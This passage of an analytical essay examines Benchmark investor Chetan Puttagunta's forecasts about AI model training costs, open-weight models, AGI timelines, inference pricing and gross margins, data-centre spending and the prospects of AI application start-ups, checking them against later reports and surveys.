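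The sum was also a poor guide to what the big laboratories would be worth. Bell puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, based on private share sales by existing shareholders. A 0.1% stake at that valuation would be worth more than an entire Benchmark fund of the old size.

The cost of a run also turned out to vary widely. Three weeks after the podcast, DeepSeek published a model called V3 that competed with the best American models of the time. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.8 million hours of Nvidia chip time, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is less than 1% of Puttagunta's $1 billion, but the two figures cover different things. DeepSeek's excludes salaries, data and all its earlier experiments. The company also already had a cluster of 2,048 chips and well over a hundred researchers and engineers, so a start-up with only $5.6 million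 could not have done the same.

### Small teams and borrowed models

A series of meetings changed Puttagunta's mind. He said that in about six weeks, Benchmark had seen teams of two to five people reach the frontier, mainly in text, with several orders of magnitude less funding than the large laboratories. He gave most of the credit to open-weight models, especially Llama.

Meta had already paid for Llama's pre-training. It reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1 alone took about 31 million chip-hours to train, which would cost about $60 million at $2 an hour. A small team could download the model for free and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples from one field. Puttagunta gave the example of a team that adapts Llama to write better code faster and sells the adapted model inside its own product. Such a team no longer needed an enormous cluster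 of chips, especially if it had only ten or so business customers. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama takes up about 140 gigabytes in its standard form, which fits on two of the data-centre chips common at the time.

A good test of the idea came within two months. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked problems. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The resulting model beat the early version of o1 on competition mathematics. This is strong evidence that a few people can get close to the frontier on a narrow task. It also shows how much such teams rely on larger companies, because Alibaba had built the base model and a Google model had written the worked solutions.

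However, Puttagunta chose the wrong supplier when he expected Llama's design to become the industry standard. He thought Llama 4 would have a large effect on developers even if it was only slightly better than Llama 3. Mark Zuckerberg was aiming higher, and said in January 2025 that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Llama 4 disappointed developers when it came out that April, and many moved to Chinese models. In the Adams Street conversation, Puttagunta acknowledged that Meta had had "their own challenges" and pointed to the many open models from China and Europe. He said that when one open developer finds a useful trick, six or seven others can catch up at once.

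Open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with closed models, but closed models still produce the big jumps, according to Tunguz (2026) in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider in some fields. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

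For many uses, a few months' delay hardly matters. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel cites many reports that recent open-weight models work as useful coding agents on consumer hardware and come close to the best closed models of late 2025. Larger companies also adapt open-weight models. Cursor, which Benchmark had backed, confirmed in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on an earlier version of Kimi.

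But none of these base models comes from a team of two to five people. Moonshot has raised billions of dollars, and Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. Small teams can adapt a model cheaply as long as such companies are willing to give away models that are expensive to train.

Puttagunta said on the podcast that Benchmark had just made its first investment in a model company, a two-person team that had reached the frontier on very little money. He did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check how good its model was or whether it stayed competitive.

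He later praised Legora on GTMnow for betting on general models, which is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for small model teams at the end of 2024. An adapted model may well beat the general ones when it comes out, but its makers have to repeat the work whenever a better general model appears.

### The forecast of general intelligence

A speaker on the podcast, probably Puttagunta, also forecast that AI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or come very close to it, in 2025. Longport's machine-translated text does not name the speakers, but the reply to the forecast turns to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and O'Shaughnessy then asks Puttagunta whether he has anything to add to Modest Proposal's assessment.

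The forecast depends heavily on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The speaker on the podcast required only that a system outperform humans in some cases, and said that by this standard AGI arguably existed already, which would mean the forecast could not fail. The speaker also gave a more specific example, that in 2025 people would be able to ask an AI system to book a whole trip and leave it to do so. In January 2025, OpenAI released an agent that could attempt this, though it was slow and often needed help.

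*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a harder test. It gave AI agents 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The typical project had taken a human professional more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent was Manus, the one Puttagunta had backed, which succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

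By OpenAI's definition, the forecast was clearly wrong for 2025. But Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the index, more than 16 times the best score of 13 months earlier. Most projects in the index don't involve programming, so the gains extend well beyond the field where Puttagunta was surest of them. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the human professional on more than half the projects, though, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can do alone at a computer.

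## The cost of running AI models and the case for investing in applications

Most companies that sell AI products never train a large model. They pay a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic each time their software sends a request to its model, or they rent chips and run an open-weight model themselves. The cost of running a trained model is called inference cost, and these companies incur it with every answer. Ordinary software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run one more time, so its makers often keep 70% to 80% of revenue as gross margin.

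Model developers usually charge by the token, which averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge more for the tokens a model writes, including any reasoning the customer never sees, than for those it reads.

On the December 2024 podcast, Puttagunta said that inference had become 100 to 200 times cheaper in two years, the steepest fall in costs he had ever seen. When Benchmark funded its first AI application companies in 2022, the best models cost about $15 to $20 per million tokens. By late 2024, according to Longport, he thought most of these companies no longer worried about model costs. They split each job into parts, sent the simple parts to small, cheap models and saved the expensive model for a few difficult requests. He put the gross margin on such work at 95%.

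He was right about the fall in prices. *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools* (2026) cites a Stanford report that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in 18 months. But that drop is for a fixed level of ability, and customers keep asking for more than GPT-3.5 could do.

### What a request costs

Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and makes 100 requests. For simplicity, the table uses one price for all tokens and counts only the cost of inference.

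| Case | Price per million tokens | Tokens per request | Cost per request | Monthly cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in 2022 | $20 | 10,000 | $0.20 | $20 | 0% |
| Price 100 times lower | $0.20 | 10,000 | $0.002 | $0.20 | 99% |
| Low price, long reasoning | $0.20 | 200,000 | $0.04 | $4 | 80% |
| Newer model, long reasoning | $10 | 200,000 | $2 | $200 | −900% |

When the model reasons at length and uses 20 times as many tokens, the request costs a fifth as much as in 2022, although each token costs a hundredth as much. If the customer also wants a newer model at $10 per million tokens, which is half the 2022 price, the request costs ten times as much as in 2022.

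Sending easy requests to a cheap model greatly reduces the cost. If 95 of the 100 requests are short and go to the cheap model, and five require long reasoning from the expensive one, the monthly cost is about $10.19 and the margin is 49%. A 95% margin would leave $1 a month for inference, less than one expensive request costs. Puttagunta's figure was therefore plausible for a product whose hard requests were rare and short, as they often were in 2024.

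AI agents make costs harder to predict because they retry and correct their own work. One company budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated task, but the cost passed $1.50, according to the *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of more than 300 software executives by the investment firm ICONIQ.

### The margins companies report

Programming tools have had gross margins far below 95%. Muppidi (2025) reported in *Replit’s Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents* that the gross margin of Replit, which lets people build software by describing it, had ranged from −14% to 36% that year. Cursor's was −23% in the quarter to January 2026 and turned positive only that spring, according to Stephanie Palazzolo and Cory Weinberg of The Information. Its margin on business customers improved mainly because it replaced some of the models it had been buying from others with its own Composer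 models.

Programming is a hard case because developers want the best model and their agents use many tokens. Across AI products generally, ICONIQ found an average gross margin of 45% in 2025 and an expected 53% in 2026. An earlier ICONIQ survey found lower margins for application companies, at 38% in 2025 and an expected 45% in 2026, according to Upstarts Media's *Startups Are Learning What AI Profits Look Like* (2026). Executives reported all these figures themselves, and some may be flattering. Palazzolo and Weinberg reported that some start-ups count part of their inference bill as marketing, which raises the gross margin without reducing the loss.

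Margins stayed low mainly because the best models did not get much cheaper. Holmes reported in *Why Replit is Betting AI Prices Will Never Come Down* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices for their best models had hardly fallen in a year, while applications had come to rely on models that needed more processing time. Crystal Huang, a partner at the venture firm GV, similarly told The Information that older models get cheaper, but laboratories can still charge a lot for each new one.

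a16z's *Questioning Margins Is a Boring Cliche* concedes that new frontier models usually cost more than the ones before. But it argues that companies using several models still gain when the older ones get cheaper. The publisher is the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Cursor, so it has an interest in the answer. There is independent support for the method, at least. According to ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026), many companies send most of their work to smaller or specially adapted models, as Puttagunta described. Others hand the problem to their customers. Among companies that charge by use, 84% pass on at least some of the token bill, according to SaaStr's *The Builder’s Economy* (2026).

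### Why he preferred applications

Puttagunta said in December 2024 that Benchmark had made 25 investments in AI companies since ChatGPT appeared two years earlier. Four were in infrastructure and nearly all the others were in applications. He said the firm had invested that fast only twice before, in the mid-1990s and around the launch of Apple's App Store. He therefore had a large financial interest in the success of applications, and he said that as an investor he hoped the models would remain stable.

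Puttagunta began his case by saying that applications captured most of the value in the internet and mobile waves. In AI, most of the early revenue has gone to chip makers. Singh, in *The App Layer Is a Trap*, cites data showing that AI companies added about $350 billion of revenue in two years, of which about 75% went to semiconductors. Puttagunta could still be right, because someone has to buy the chips before anyone can sell the applications, and application revenue grew more than tenfold in the same period. But one of Benchmark's own successes is a chip maker, Cerebras. Benchmark invested early in the company, whose shares rose strongly after it went public in 2026, according to Paul Irving on GTMnow.

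A developer might spend six months building tools to help a model read long contracts, then find that the next model doesn't need them. Puttagunta said many application companies had put off such work for a year and a half. He thought that if the laboratories now concentrated on test-time compute, developers could expect better answers that took longer to produce, and could safely invest in speeding them up. He said the companies whose boards he sat on were already doing so.

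The models did not stay stable. o3 and R1 appeared within weeks, and large improvements have continued since. Application companies coped by making models easy to replace. ICONIQ found in its mid-2026 survey that the share of companies using Anthropic's models had risen from 51% to 81% over the previous six months, and that the average company used more than three suppliers. Matan Grinberg, who runs the coding company Factory, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Factory’s Matan Grinberg* that tools that work with any model do better than tools designed around one.

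Puttagunta also underestimated people's patience. He said users would not wait 30 minutes for a better answer, and that background jobs were uncommon and hard to sell. Four months later Benchmark led the investment in Manus, whose agent does this kind of background work, and customers paid for it.

**The last mile** is the work of turning a capable model into something a particular business can use, such as connecting it to the company's records, fitting it to the staff's routines and meeting security rules. Puttagunta thought the model makers were unlikely to build these tools, but they have built many of them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents that compete with Cursor, which has also been their customer. Sacra's *Filip Kozera, CEO of Wordware, on the rise of vibe doing* lists Anthropic's Claude Cowork among the agents now competing in the field Manus opened up. In June 2026, The Information's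 *Anthropic's Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* discussed fears of cannibalisation after Anthropic put Claude into Slack, the workplace chat program.

Specialised applications seem better protected from competition with AI model companies. Anthropic released a legal plug-in for Cowork, its general-purpose product, early in 2026, and the shares of several legal publishers fell sharply. Legora still kept growing, though it's too early to know whether law firms will keep paying for both Cowork and Legora.

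Puttagunta expected established software companies to be slow competitors in AI applications. He thought these applications needed new data systems and new interfaces, and he doubted that an established company would stop selling for two years to rebuild. Such companies may not have to stop selling, however. Those in the ICONIQ survey that did not start out in AI expected AI products to bring in an average of 42% of their revenue in 2026, up from 32% in 2025. SaaStr notes that this average counts small and large companies equally. Some of the revenue may also come from old products with an AI feature added, but even a modest AI feature can persuade a customer not to switch.

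Lower margins are another reason for established companies to hesitate. *AI and the Future of Software*, by the consulting firm BCG, advises them to give AI products a separate team and separate accounts, and to expect gross margins of 50% to 60% at first. A company used to 80% may find the drop hard to explain to its shareholders.

### Spending on data centres

Modest Proposal made a different argument on the podcast, about the timing of the spending. A laboratory might spend $20 billion to $40 billion on equipment to train a model before it knew whether customers would pay for it. With test-time compute, more of the cost comes when someone uses the model, which is also when the revenue comes in. He expected this to make investment more orderly. It might also favour smaller data centres near users over enormous ones built wherever power was cheap.

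Heavy use doesn't always bring in revenue, because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* reports that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025 against revenue of $20 billion. Cloud companies also have to build data centres long before customers need them. Modest Proposal acknowledged this when he repeated Amazon's description of its cloud business as logistics, meaning that it must forecast demand years ahead.

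Investment has not become calmer. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, or 80% more, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Modest Proposal expected heavy construction to continue until 2026 or 2027, so the calm he predicted may only be late. But he had hoped the industry would avoid spending this far ahead of demand.

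Puttagunta said in 2024 that a chip shortage no longer held back small teams as it had in 2022. He described a financial company that had bought chips in advance and had so many idle that running another AI application on them was practically free. He added that developers would eventually use up any spare capacity.

By June 2026, Puttagunta was citing a shortage of US data-centre capacity as a reason for backing Starcloud. Others in the business described the same shortage. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed almost unlimited demand and bottlenecks in chip manufacturing in Invest Like the Best's *The Infinite Demand for Tokens, Claude Mythos, and Supply Constraints* (2026). Tuhin Srivastava, whose company Baseten runs models for other businesses, said that a good cloud provider would supply Nvidia's B200 chip only on a contract of three to five years, with 20%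 to 30% paid in advance (Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud*). A start-up with a few million dollars can't easily sign such a contract, so it has to rent from a company that has and pay that company's margin.

### The comparison with the cloud

On The Peel in March 2026, Puttagunta placed AI in the history of business software, which moved from mainframes to networks of office computers, then to the internet and the cloud. Each change made it easier to start a software company, and many more people did. He argued that today's cloud software companies are repeating the mistake of the vendors they displaced, whose customers had to run programs on their own machines.

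His main example on GTMnow was Salesforce, which overtook Siebel, then the leading supplier of customer management software. He thought new cloud applications had their best opening between 2009 and 2012, which narrowed over the next ten years as the winners became established. He expects the same with AI. In law, he said, customers spend about $40 billion a year on software and $1 trillion on services, so the opening will last until someone takes a large share of both. He also predicted that companies would go from about five AI suppliers to about 100 "very quickly", just as buying Salesforce had led them to buy other cloud software.

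The comparison leaves out counterexamples such as Microsoft and Adobe, which moved their own products to the cloud and grew enormously. Salesforce also had an advantage over many AI companies because it did not have to buy the most important part of its product from a competitor.

Puttagunta also argued on The Peel that established software companies should make large acquisitions of AI start-ups. There is a good case for this, since the buyer gets a working product without a long rebuild and the start-up gets a sales force. He told GTMnow that an established vendor might assign 100 people to a single large customer, while a start-up could spare five. But Benchmark owns stakes in the kind of start-ups he wants those companies to buy, and he had already seen Salesforce buy MuleSoft and Workday buy Scout RFP. The biggest buyers of his AI investments so far have been Meta and SpaceX, which develop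 AI models themselves and are not established sellers of business software.

### What customers pay for when code is cheap

By June 2026, Puttagunta thought the cost of producing another line of code was approaching zero. Customers who can have an AI agent write a simple application in an hour won't pay much for someone else's. He said they would still pay for a product they found too much trouble to maintain themselves, and for a supplier who understood their work. He expected software companies to become more like service providers, perhaps paid according to results. Learning a customer's business takes time, so he suggested a start-up might now take longer to earn its first $1 million, even if the next $99 million came faster.

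Companies are moving slowly in this direction. In six months, the share of companies in the ICONIQ surveys that charge by results rose from 18% to 23%. Half of them planned to expand their use of "forward-deployed engineers", who adapt the product for individual customers.

This is hard to reconcile with a 95% gross margin because those engineers are expensive. A company paid by results also bears the extra cost when a model needs ten attempts instead of one. Puttagunta may be right that such a company is harder to replace, but its finances will be less like those of the software companies he became known for backing.

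His argument about the pace of change also reversed. In 2024 he hoped for stable models so that developers could plan. In 2026 he said models were improving every month or even every week, so customers needed a supplier they trusted to guide them. Both arguments can be true, but together they make application companies a good investment whether models change quickly or slowly, so an investor can't use the pace of new models to judge whether he is right.

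### Who keeps the savings

The best case against application companies is that they can grow fast but may not keep much of the money. They depend on a few suppliers, who charge extra for the newest models and sell competing products. A company that saves money with an older model risks losing customers to a rival with a better one. When inference gets cheaper for everybody, competition pushes companies to cut their prices or spend the savings on longer reasoning. *Involution*, published in the newsletter dadalogue, points out that margins are about 75% for chip suppliers and shrink closer to applications. Singh puts application margins at 0% to 30%, well below the ICONIQ figures.

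Singh also cites the investor Gavin Baker, who said that AI had so far destroyed value among application companies overall, even counting Cursor and Cognition, another maker of coding agents. That total includes older software companies, many of which Puttagunta expects to lose. A venture fund can do well without owning them, and Benchmark needed only a stake in Cursor. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, less than six months after a quarter in which Cursor lost money on serving its customers.

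Low margins matter more for companies that have to justify their valuations as independent companies. Investors valued Legora at 56 times its annual recurring revenue. Legora has not published its gross margin, but that valuation would be 70 times its yearly gross profit at a margin of 80%, and 112 times at a margin of 50%.
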